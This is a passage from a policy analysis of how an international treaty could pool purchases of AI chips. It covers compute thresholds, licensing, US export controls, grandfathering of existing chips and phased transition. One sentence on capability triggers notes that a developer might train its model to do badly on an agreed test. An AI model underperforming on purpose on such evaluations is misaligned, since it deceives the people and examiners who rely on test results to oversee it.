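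A chip definition alone would also cover far too many buyers, because the limit of 4,800 TPP is less than a third of an H100's. Even a hospital buying one server would have to go through the shared buyer. A rule for frontier compute also needs a minimum quantity. The latest American rule sets the minimum at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, for access by certain foreign companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An earlier rule, which the government never enforced, let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP, or roughly 1,700 H100s, a year to each recipient without an individual licence, as Export Compliance Daily reported.

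Both figures are tiny compared with what a frontier developer uses. An exclusive purchasing rule could start much higher, for instance at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and still cover every serious frontier developer. The American pilot for researchers, with about 5,000, could keep buying for itself. The rule would have to count all the chips a company controls, or developers would avoid it by dividing their chips among subsidiaries and sites. The latest American rule similarly treats "linked data centers" that work as a single pool as one site, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

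The rule must also cover renting. American law stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US government now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered many of these rentals, which surprised companies that had relied on a narrower reading. A treaty that required members to *buy* through the pool would invite the same dispute. The treaty should instead require them to *obtain* compute through the pool, whether by purchase, lease or cloud contract.

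### A moving threshold

Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Chips get faster and more plentiful, so more buyers reach a given amount of compute each year. Algorithms also improve, so developers need less compute to build a model with a given ability. The first trend is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, so the right adjustment depends on what the rule is for.

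Suppose a rule's threshold starts at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall to 25,000 after two years. But if the rule is meant to cover only the largest buyers, the threshold should rise with the market. The computing power of new chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the threshold would reach 625,000 after two years, 25 times the other threshold.

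A pool meant to limit dangerous abilities would need the falling threshold, and would gradually have to deal with thousands of ordinary companies. A pool meant to slow a race between the biggest developers could use the rising threshold, but smaller developers could eventually build today's frontier models without buying through the pool.

Either way, someone must have the power to change the threshold quickly. Amending Euratom's supply chapter requires a unanimous vote in the Council, and the review after seven years produced no decision. A treaty on AI compute could let the shared buyer's board adjust the threshold by majority vote, within agreed limits, and could specify what happens if the board fails to act. The US Commerce Department has a faster method. It can notify a company individually that it needs a licence for particular items, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote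 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Governments might hesitate to give an international body that much discretion over their own firms.

### Binding the companies

Because companies buy most frontier compute, the rule would have to bind them too. Governments could do this by licensing company purchases, by making companies order through the shared buyer, or by taking over their projects.

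Licensing is the mildest option. A company would negotiate with Nvidia or a cloud provider as it does now, then ask the shared buyer to approve the contract. This is very close to Euratom's simplified procedure. Governments would learn about large orders and have a chance to block them, with fairly little delay. Still, the five largest American buyers spend about $2.5 billion a day, so an eight-day review would keep around $20 billion of spending waiting for approval at any time, though much of it would be for buildings and other equipment. The greater danger is that approval becomes automatic, as France said it had for uranium.

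The licences could have more effect if the shared buyer attached conditions to them, such as requiring companies to sell it a small share of their machine time at cost. Five per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have been 87,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the first-phase minimum for a large European gigafactory. Companies would object, and would pass some of the cost on to customers, but governments could obtain a lot of compute this way without queuing for new chips.

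The second option, ordering through the shared buyer, would resemble Euratom's original system and give the pool real control over who gets scarce chips. But companies would have to disclose their plans to a body run by governments, some of which support their competitors. Proportional rationing would also give companies a reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose the pool can obtain 1 million chips and two companies each need 750,000. If both order honestly, each gets 500,000. If one orders 1.5 million, it gets about 667,000 and its rival gets about 333,000. Demanding advance payments, as Euratom's Agency can, would make exaggeration more expensive, but companies with tens of billions of dollars to spend could probably afford them.

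Chips that companies design for themselves would need separate treatment. Google has its own AI chips made and installs them in its own data centres, so there may be no ordinary sale for a purchasing rule to cover. A right of option would solve this legal problem by requiring Google to offer the chips to the pool before using them. But an exception for a producer's own needs, like the one in the Euratom Treaty, would free Google, one of the world's largest owners of AI compute, from that requirement.

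Absorbing the companies' projects would be the most complete solution, and by far the most expensive. MAGIC, a proposed multinational laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI development, is based on this idea. The five largest American buyers are now investing capital at a rate of about $920 billion a year. Taking over only a tenth of this would require $92 billion a year, about eight times all the public money that Europe plans for its gigafactories. If the pool took over OpenAI or Anthropic, it would not acquire most of the chips they use, because those are rented. It would have to take over the cloud contracts too, and decide whether to keep serving the companies' customers.

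Licensing therefore looks like the only one of the three options that governments could introduce soon. It would also move the arrangement from shared purchasing toward joint control.

### Enforcing the rule through suppliers

The French case shows why a shared buyer can't rely on courts to enforce its monopoly. About three years passed between the Commission's inquiries and the judgment. In that time, a developer could train several generations of models, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold at the recent rate. Voiding a purchase after the chips are installed would not undo what the buyer had already done with them.

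Stopping unauthorised sales would be much easier than finding every unauthorised data centre, because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and even fewer manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200 for Nvidia, for example, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Governments could legally bar these suppliers from filling large orders without the shared buyer's approval. They would still need checks against resale and smuggling, including chip registries and inspections.

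The United States already controls advanced chips at the manufacturing and packaging stage. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved the designer or the designer meets its standard conditions. A designer based in Israel, for instance, cannot meet those conditions and needs specific approval, according to Holland & Knight. A shared buyer could work similarly, with factories checking for its approval before releasing chips.

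Importing countries can also enforce a rule. China's government has restricted imports of the H200 even though Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Republic World, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stored chips have as much computing power as all seven European gigafactories must have after expansion. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Members of a pool could use customs checks in the same way to stop their own companies from importing chips privately, but those checks would not stop the companies from renting chips abroad.

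### The American veto

Enforcement through suppliers works only if the governments with power over those suppliers agree. The US government has the most power because its export law covers many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The table shows the main rules in late 2026, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describe them.

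| Destination or user | Does the supplier need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they take delivery | Yes. For China, Washington considers the H200 and weaker chips case by case, and normally refuses better ones |
| About 40 countries on an older list | Yes, with special terms for the United Arab Emirates |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, since November, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files reports |
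| Countries on neither list, such as Germany and Japan | Not because of the destination alone |
| Any foreign data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP | Yes, since November, case by case |

Washington presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates, and companies on an approved list need no licence. The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for most of the world. A purely European pool can therefore buy chips more freely than the older rule would have allowed. But the concession is unilateral, and Washington has said it may add more countries to the list.

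A broader pool would quickly run into the American rules. If it had a site in Germany with 25,000 H100-equivalents and let Chinese companies use 4% of them, those companies would have 1,000, which is over the limit of about 750. Suppliers would then need American permission to deliver more chips to the site, and its operator would need permission to keep serving those companies. A site in Brazil would normally need a licence for its chips from the start, whoever used them.

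American control can also continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre starts giving companies from restricted countries more than the permitted amount of compute, its owner or operator must get authorisation for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start of the rule, to obtain a licence. A pool could own its chips, host them in a friendly country, and still need American authorisation to admit a new member.

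Suppliers must also find out who a foreign data centre's customers are, and whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows a licence is necessary. This resembles the American demand for the name of every user of enriched uranium. A shared buyer that ordered a large block of chips before deciding who would use them might have to explain its access rules to the US government before the chips could be delivered.

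The legal basis for the controls on cloud services is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. A bill to give it clear authority passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not become law, so a court might limit these controls. A court would be much less likely to question the older power to refuse a licence for the chips themselves, which is enough for a veto.

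Washington can use that power to put American customers first. Since January, exporters seeking a licence to sell H200-class chips to China have had to certify that the sales will not delay deliveries to customers in the United States or take factory capacity from them. According to Mayer Brown, the total computing power exported must also stay below half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers for domestic use. These conditions don't apply to Europe or Japan. If Washington extended them, a shared buyer with the exclusive right to buy for all its members could still have to wait behind American companies.

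If the United States joined, this veto would become the pool's strongest means of enforcement, because Washington could require the shared buyer's approval for every export licence. But export law does not cover sales inside the United States, where most AI compute goes. Congress would have to pass a separate law to make Amazon, Google or Microsoft buy compute for their American data centres through the shared buyer.

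## Existing national chips and contracts

When an exclusive purchasing rule takes effect, its members will already have chips in service, chips on order and cloud contracts that run for years. Companies hold most of them. If a treaty confiscated all this, holders would sue and few countries would sign. But if it exempted them permanently, shared purchasing might never replace national buying. The usual compromise is grandfathering, which lets holders keep rights they had before a new rule, either for a time or permanently. Euratom's founders did this for contracts with outsiders. Grandfathering AI chips is harder because existing chips quickly become a small share of the world's total, even as better software keeps making them more useful.

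### Five ways to treat old chips

The table shows a hypothetical case in which a member owns 100,000 H100s when the rule starts and a fifth of the remaining chips go out of service each year.

| Treatment | What the member has after three years | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent national right | At least 100,000 H100-equivalents, because it may replace what wears out | Separate buying never ends |
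| Right that expires after two years | Nothing outside the pool | 64,000 working chips need a new owner or go to waste |
| Right that lasts as long as the hardware | About 51,000 H100s | The member has a reason to keep obsolete chips running |
| Buy-out | Money | The two sides have to agree on a price |
| Contribution to the pool | A share of the pool's machine time | The two sides have to agree on how the share changes as the chips age |

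Switching chips off at a fixed date would be wasteful in a shortage. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, Google said that even its eight-year-old AI chips were fully used, and Nvidia said that much of its six-year-old generation was sold out in the cloud. A treaty with an expiry date should therefore specify who takes over the chips when it expires.

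A fair buy-out price is hard to set. Epoch AI uses a cost of about $25,000 for an H100, which makes the member's chips worth $2.5 billion when new. It puts Amazon's Trainium2 chip at $4,000, or roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent, so refunding original costs would pay H100 owners about four times as much as Trainium2 owners for the same computing power. Most owners would reject depreciated cost as too low, because rental prices have risen. IFP reports that the typical price of renting an H200, the H100's successor, rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. At $4.00, a chip rented around the clock brings in about $35,000 a year before electricity and other costs, slightly more than the $30,000–34,000 that a new one cost online. Europe plans to put up to €10 billion of public money into its gigafactories, which would buy out only about 460,000 H100s at their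 original price, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

A member that contributes existing chips avoids most of the cash payment. Suppose one member brings 100,000 H100-equivalents, the others bring 400,000, and the pool then doubles in size every year, reaching 4 million after three years. If the first member kept its original 20% share, it could use 800,000 H100-equivalents, mostly paid for by others. If its share were based only on its surviving chips, it would have 1.3%, or about 51,000, the same number it would have had by keeping them out of the pool. Large holders will ask for the fixed share, and everyone else will prefer the shrinking one. A share that declines on an agreed schedule, more slowly than the chips wear out, would give holders some reason to contribute without making later buyers pay for them indefinitely.

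### How quickly the old share shrinks

Suppose that each year owners retire a fraction d of the remaining old chips, and the world's installed base (all AI chips in service, measured by computing power) grows by a factor of G. After t years, the old chips' share of the total is ((1 − d)/G)^t. For example, if d = 0.2 and G = 2, then after one year 80% of the old chips remain in a base twice as large, so their share is 40%. It falls to 16% after two years and 6.4% after three.

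Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total roughly tripled in 2025, and an older Epoch AI series shows it growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Yearly growth factor G | Old chips' share after three years, 20% retired each year | Share if owners retire none |
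|---|---|---|
| 2 (illustration) | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 2.6 (latest year) | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 3 (2025) | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 3.3 (average since 2022) | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic while demand keeps old chips busy. Even then, the old chips would make up less than 6% of the total at any of the recent growth rates. Their share of the work done by AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could be smaller still. Epoch AI finds that capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips are better at it than their basic speed suggests. At that rate, the old chips' share would be about 0.5% after three years if 20% of them were retired each year.

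These numbers depend on continued growth. A pool meant to slow a race between developers would try to reduce G, which would make the old chips more important. If the installed base grew by only 20% a year, the old chips would still make up 30% of the total after three years. Generous grandfathering is therefore a bigger concession for a pool that wants restraint than for one that intends to keep buying heavily.

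### What the surviving chips can do

A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot of compute, especially if developers find ways to get more from each chip. If algorithms become e times as efficient each year, the surviving old chips can do ((1 − d) × e)^t times the original work after t years. With illustrative values of d = 0.2 and e = 3, this comes to 2.4^3, or about 13.8, after three years. The imaginary member would have only 51,000 of its H100s left, but they could do work that would have taken about 1.4 million H100s when the rule began.

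The value of e is very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a central estimate of 3.22 with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. At the central estimate, the surviving chips could do about 17 times the original work after three years, while the 90% range gives 1.9 to 157 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, which gives 4 to 111 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates how much models improved for a fixed amount of training compute, with results from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its own capability scale.

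Small clusters may benefit much less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency might have improved only 20-fold over ten years for very small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. That is about 1.35-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. At the lower rate, the surviving chips could do only about 1.3 times the original work after three years. Frontier developers' runs are far larger, so a member with 100,000 H100s could still see large gains, but the finding suggests that a university's old cluster is less of a worry than the 13.8 figure implies. The same paper attributes 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change of model design, from older networks to the transformer. Efficiency may therefore improve in jumps that can't be predicted in a treaty schedule.

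New chips run the better algorithms too, so higher efficiency does not restore the old chips' share. That falling share should reassure members who mainly want to keep any one country from dominating, but the old chips' rising output is a concern for members who want to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. Tadepalli's simulations give a reason to take this concern seriously. In 49% of them, AI systems that do AI research speed up progress in a self-sustaining way, with no additional chips or human researchers. His model leaves out possible bottlenecks in training and experiments, so the risk may be lower. If he is right, though, a grandfathering rule that relied on old hardware becoming obsolete could be too slow, and the old chips would need limits on how their owners may use them as well as an end date.

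### Orders, cloud contracts and spare parts

A grandfathering rule can cover far more chips if it includes those on order. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running, depending on how long installation takes. A treaty that protected chips in service on that date would have covered 4 to 8 million fewer H100 equivalents than one that protected chips already sold.

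Orders for chips not yet made could add even more. IFP reports that Nvidia expected orders worth $500 billion for its two newest generations in 2025 and 2026, and that its chief executive later forecast at least $1 trillion of sales through 2027. Letting members take delivery of another year's orders has the same effect as making the cut-off date a year later. In the first illustration, the protected chips' share three years after the rule starts would be 16% instead of 6.4%.

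Orders are also much easier to inflate than deliveries. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia produced about 250,000 more by March, but it had stopped shipping to China by November. A treaty that honoured every signed order would have given those companies rights to more than a million chips that did not exist. A safer treaty would protect only orders that are largely paid for and have a fixed delivery date and a data centre with power. The shared buyer could take over the remaining contracts, keep their place in the manufacturer's queue, and give the original customers first use of some of the machine time.

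Cloud contracts make it unclear whether the chips' owner or the customer holds the right. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year. If xAI could claim the chips as their owner and Anthropic could claim them as their user, the treaty would protect the same chips twice. If only xAI held the right, Anthropic could lose access when the contract ended, while xAI could rent out its protected chips and ask the pool for new ones. One solution would be to attach a single right to each chip, let the customer use that right until the current contract ends, and then return it to the owner. Automatic renewals would have to count as new contracts.

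Many cloud contracts also specify an amount of electrical power instead of particular chips. For instance, Anthropic's recent agreements with Amazon and Google are for several gigawatts. A provider could install faster chips without changing the contracted wattage, which would increase the customer's protected computing power. The treaty would have to convert such contracts into H100-equivalents on the cut-off date and treat any later increase in computing power as a new purchase.

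Replacement parts create the same problem on a smaller scale. The treaty could leave power supplies, cables and cooling equipment unrestricted, because they keep old chips running without making them faster, but it would need to limit the performance of replacement chips. IFP's comparison implies that Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H200, which has the same computing power as an H100. If the imaginary member replaced every H100 it retired with one B200, after three years it would still have 100,000 chips, but with the computing power of more than 160,000 H100s. Under a hardware-life right, even replacements of equal speed would have to come through the pool, because otherwise the right would become permanent.

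### Buying before the cut-off date

If governments announce today that only chips acquired before next January will be exempt, they all have a reason to buy before then. Stockpiling costs little, because the buyer can use the chips at once. It also favors whoever can pay the most. IFP reports that some customers have offered chip manufacturers double the usual price to secure supply. Factories are already close to full capacity, so a rush of orders would probably add few chips in the short run. It would mostly shift chips from poorer members to richer ones and lengthen the queue that the shared buyer inherits.

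The simplest remedy is a retroactive cut-off date that falls before the negotiations became public. Purchases after that date would earn no exemption. But some buyers will have ordered in good faith, and courts in many countries are suspicious of laws that change the consequences of past transactions. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting buyers who missed the cut-off keep using their chips, while counting those chips against their share of the pool to remove the advantage of buying early.

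A more lenient rule would cap the number of chips each member can exempt. Suppose a member held 100,000 H100-equivalents one year before the talks. If its stock had grown with the world total, at 2.6-fold a year, it would hold 260,000 by the time the rule took effect. The treaty could exempt that amount and require the member to offer anything above it to the pool at cost. If the member actually held 400,000, it would have to offer 140,000. Negotiators would argue over the allowed growth rate, because an average rate would penalise fast-growing countries and give countries that had bought little an allowance they could not use. The cap would still make it hard to gain much from a last-minute order.

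Dates and caps work only if it is known what members held. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners or data centre operators report which chips they have and where. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a minimal version could rely on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Comparing sales records with owners' declarations would catch many errors.

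*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, goes further by requiring governments to register existing chip clusters and consolidate them in monitored sites within 120 days. Owners would have to give notice of transfers and could not destroy chips without supervision. But the draft is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, so its inspectors would mostly look for hidden chips. Inspectors for a pool that rewarded past holdings would also have to look for chips that were broken, counted twice or never delivered. Smuggled chips would be especially awkward, because recognising those already in China would reward lawbreaking, while excluding them would give their owners a strong reason to keep them out of the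 inventory.

### Free allowances in Europe's carbon market

When governments hand out rights based on past use, the heaviest users can receive the most, as happened in the EU Emissions Trading System. Since 2005, power stations and heavy industry have had to surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. EU law required governments to give away at least 95% of allowances from 2005 to 2007, and at least 90% from 2008 to 2012. Most governments based each plant's allocation largely on its recent emissions, so a plant that had emitted twice as much as another could expect roughly twice as many allowances.

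Power companies profited because free allowances still had a market price. A company that burned coal gave up the chance to sell its allowances, and it included that lost income in the price of electricity. When an allowance costs €20, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour uses €18 of allowances for each megawatt-hour. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, estimated that between 60% and 100% of such costs reached electricity prices in Germany and the Netherlands. The plant would therefore earn an extra €11 to €18 per megawatt-hour for allowances it had received free.

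The total sums were large, although estimates vary widely. In a 2008 report for the environmental group WWF, the analysts Point Carbon forecast windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion for power companies in five countries between 2008 and 2012. Carbon prices later fell well below the report's assumptions, so the real figure was probably lower. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft estimated in 2016 that heavy industry had gained more than €24 billion between 2008 and 2014.

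Poor data made things worse, because governments had set the first allocations without reliable, independently checked records. In 2006 the first verified figures showed that companies had received more allowances than they needed. The price fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007. Most governments also took allowances away from plants that closed, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. A right that lasts as long as the hardware would give owners the same reason to keep old chips running.

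Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their allowances, mainly at auction, with temporary exceptions in some lower-income member states. Industry still receives many for free, but the amounts depend on the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product instead of each plant's own past emissions. Under a 2023 reform, free allowances for steel, cement and several other products are to end by 2034, as a carbon charge on imports replaces them. Ending most free allocation therefore took eight years for electricity and will take almost thirty for some industries. After eight years at G = 2 and d = 0.2, old chips would provide less than 0.1% of the world's compute. Rights tied to hardware would become negligible long before governments could agree to abolish them, but a permanent right to a share of capacity could last as long as Europe's free allowances.

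Chip owners have a better claim than the power companies did because they paid for their chips, so their windfall would be only the value that the new rule added. If restrictions on private buying raised rents by another $0.80 an hour, as the shortage did for H200s in 2025, a company renting out 100,000 H200s full time would gain about $700 million a year. The pool could recover some of this with a fee on protected chips, or by auctioning the right to keep them outside the pool after a certain date. An auction would raise money for members with little compute, but it would favour the companies that already have the most. A fee that rose each year would be simpler and would encourage owners to hand over chips they barely needed.

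### The leaders' price for joining

Grandfathering existing chips and contracts would reward the countries that bought most, above all the United States. Countries that were too poor to buy chips, or could not get an American licence for them, would start with almost nothing. The pool is meant to calm the race, but the countries that contributed most to that race would keep the most.

The leading countries can reply that they don't have to join, and that the pool would be weak without them. Scher and colleagues offer them a different inducement, which is power over the rules. Their draft agreement would limit these countries' freedom over their chips by monitoring existing clusters, but it would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

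Letting countries keep temporary rights to their old chips seems a reasonable way to get them to join. If the world's installed compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and owners retire a fifth of their old chips annually, America's existing chips would fall from about 72% of the world's compute to about 2% in three years. Other members could probably accept temporary American rights to those chips, provided the treaty also restricted dangerous uses of them in the meantime. But because the chips' share would shrink so quickly, Washington might not consider these rights much of a concession. American companies would care far more about how soon they get the next generation of chips than about keeping the last one.

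## Moving to shared purchasing in stages

Moving in stages would give the shared buyer's staff time to learn, and members time to see whether the arrangement works. If governments instead switched all their orders to the shared buyer on a single day, the new organisation would have to start with some of the largest hardware orders in the world. A treaty can tie the stages to dates, events such as a new AI capability, or the arrival of new members.

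### Steps fixed by date

Suppose a group of countries has 100 units of compute when its treaty takes effect, all of it national. The group's compute doubles every year and nobody retires any chips. The shared buyer handles 25% of new purchases in the first year, 50% in the second, 75% in the third and all of them in the fourth.

| Year | New purchases | Bought by the pool | Pool's total | National total | Pool's share of the base |
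|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 175 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 125 | 275 | 31.3% |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 425 | 375 | 53.1% |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 1,225 | 375 | 76.6% |

When a base doubles every year, half of it is always less than a year old. The pool's share is therefore the average of its share a year earlier and its share of the year's purchases. More generally, if the base grows by a factor of G and the pool makes a fraction p of the purchases, its share goes from s to s/G + p × (1 − 1/G).

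The pool takes three years to reach a majority, and national compute almost quadruples in that time. That may not matter to members who mainly want fair access to machine time, but it is a serious flaw for those who want to slow a race between developers. Both figures depend on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth factor G | Pool's share after year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | National total after year 4 |
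|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.2% | 11.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% | 134 |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 22.2% | 39.8% | 59.9% | 203 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 31.3% | 53.1% | 76.6% | 375 |
| 2.6 (recent world rate) | 15.4% | 36.7% | 60.3% | 84.7% | 698 |

If the base grows only 20% a year, the pool still owns little more than a third of it after buying all the new chips in the fourth year, because there are so few to buy. If the base grows at the recent world rate, the pool ends up with 85% of it, but national holdings grow sevenfold in the meantime. So if the pool slowed the buildout, it would also take longer to own a majority of the base.

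A late start matters more than it seems to. If the base keeps doubling, taking the first step a year late lowers the pool's share at the end of the fourth year from 76.6% to 53.1%. It also raises the level at which national holdings eventually stop growing from 375 units to 750, and each further year of delay doubles that level again.

The phase-in matters less than the starting date. If members waited two years and then sent all their purchases to the pool, the pool would have 75% of the base after the fourth year, almost as much as with four gradual steps. But it would own nothing for the first two years and would have no experience when the big orders arrived. Gradual steps also reduce the incentive to buy early. Under the gradual schedule, a country that moves an order for 100 units from the third year to the second keeps 50 of them outside the pool instead of 25. With a single switch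 at the start of the third year, it would keep all 100 instead of none.

The great advantage of setting dates in advance is that later steps need no further agreement. If governments are still arguing about AI policy in the third year, the pool's share of purchases rises to 75% anyway. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to changes in what AI can do. If a developer trained a model with alarming abilities ten months after the start, the pool would own less than an eighth of the group's compute, and the next step would still be two months away.

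### Steps set off by events

A treaty could instead move to the next stage after a specified event, such as a model passing an agreed test of its skill at cyberattacks, a serious incident, or proof that inspectors can reliably count members' chips.

A capability trigger can speed up the move to shared purchasing by about a year. In the example with doubling, suppose a model passes the test at the end of the first year and the pool immediately takes over all purchases. Its share reaches 56.3% after the second year, more than it would otherwise have had after the third. Even so, a rule about purchases is a slow way to restrain AI development, because the model that set off the trigger already exists and runs on chips that members bought earlier, and factories may have sold the following year's output in advance.

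Someone also has to decide whether the event has occurred. A developer that expects to lose its right to buy chips has a reason to avoid the test, or to train its model to do badly on it. Governments could reduce this problem by letting independent examiners run the tests and making the next step automatic. If the step needs a vote, members have to negotiate again when they have the most to lose.

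Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, but a trigger based on them takes effect only after the damage is done. Members would also have a reason to hide small incidents or blame them on ordinary software faults. A verification trigger protects honest members, since nobody gives up national purchases before inspectors can detect cheating, but a member that prefers the first stage can prolong it by being slow to admit the inspectors.

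When AI advances faster than negotiations, capability triggers may be met before the shared buyer is ready, and verification triggers may never be met. A sensible plan would set a default date for each step. Capabilities and incidents could bring that date forward, and missing verification could delay it, but only by a fixed number of months.

### Starting with a few members

A small group can agree faster than a large one, and it can admit others later. But the pool can never buy more than its members do. The United States receives 78% of new AI compute, so a pool that bought for every other country, including China, would handle only 22% of new purchases, less than the 25% that the pool in the example takes in its first year.

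Fast progress makes this worse, because countries outside the pool keep buying while the members negotiate over admission. Latecomers normally have to accept the founders' rules, but one with three-quarters of the world's new compute could demand new ones, and its bargaining position would improve with every year it waited. Adding members in stages is a good way to phase in a pool whose founders include the largest buyer, but for a group of mid-sized states it is mostly a way to get started.

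### An allied project in five phases

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, uses both events and membership to define the stages in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies to buy chips, build clusters and train frontier models.

| Phase | What happens | What must hold first |
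|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | States settle the structure, funding, private partners and location of a pilot | The US and its allies want the project and will commit capital |
| 2. Pilot | The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model | The next generation of chips is on order, land and power are available, and security can withstand foreign spies |
| 3. Gradual scaling | It buys the next generation of chips, builds a larger cluster and trains a larger model | Members judge the pilot a success, and then each later stage |
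| 4. Folding in other projects | Chip makers sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps only to it | The project is going well enough for private and national developers to join |
| 5. Agreements with adversaries | Rivals such as China receive information and perhaps inspections, but not membership | Monitoring can reassure rivals without exposing secrets |

The pilot would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, because Belfield assumes that other customers will already have ordered the best current ones by the time governments agree. This suits slow public procurement and avoids a bidding war in a shortage, but it also delays the pilot. If the talks, the wait for chips and the pilot itself each take a year, members will make their first decision about scaling three years after the talks began. At the recent growth rate, the world's installed base would have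 grown about 18-fold by then.

After the pilot, members would decide on a new stage roughly every one to two years, so governments would not have to commit hundreds of billions at the outset. The proposal compares this to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members paid for a series of ever larger particle accelerators and could stop after any of them. But the proposal does not define success, and it expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting allies and companies, so in practice Washington would decide when each stage was complete.

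The fourth phase comes closest to exclusive purchasing. Private companies could still train frontier models, but they would not get the newest chips unless they joined. The project would use each generation of chips for a time and then sell or transfer it to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. The project's share of the installed base would depend heavily on how long it kept the chips. If the rule covered all AI chips and the installed base grew 2.6-fold a year, the project would hold about 85% of the base at any time if it kept every chip for two years, and about 62% if it kept them for one.

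Two of the arguments for the project look weaker than when Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024. He expected frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, among the largest corporate investments ever, and saw this as a reason for states to share the bill. The five largest American buyers now spend about that much every quarter. He also assumes that frontier models will continue to need ever larger clusters, but acknowledges that the case would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

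The order of the phases also limits what the project can do about a race. China would be excluded throughout because of the risk of espionage, and the preference given to the project would keep the best chips from China. Belfield thinks a joint project would still be less threatening than a purely American one, because a surprise attack is harder to plan with allies and companies involved. Rivals would also worry less about a secret second cluster when the known one was taking so much money. These points are reasonable, but the reassurance would not come until the last phase. If each phase took two years, China would have spent eight years watching a project designed to stay ahead of it.

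### The coal and steel market

The European Coal and Steel Community moved national industries under common rules on a detailed timetable. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority that other countries could join. Six countries signed a treaty on 18 April 1951, and it took effect on 23 July 1952. The High Authority, the Community's executive, started work that August. It opened the common market for coal and iron ore on 10 February 1953, and for steel on 1 May.

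The Community removed tariffs and quotas between its members and supervised prices, subsidies and investment, but it did not buy coal or own mines. Its experience therefore offers many lessons on getting reluctant industries through a transition, but few on running a shared buyer.

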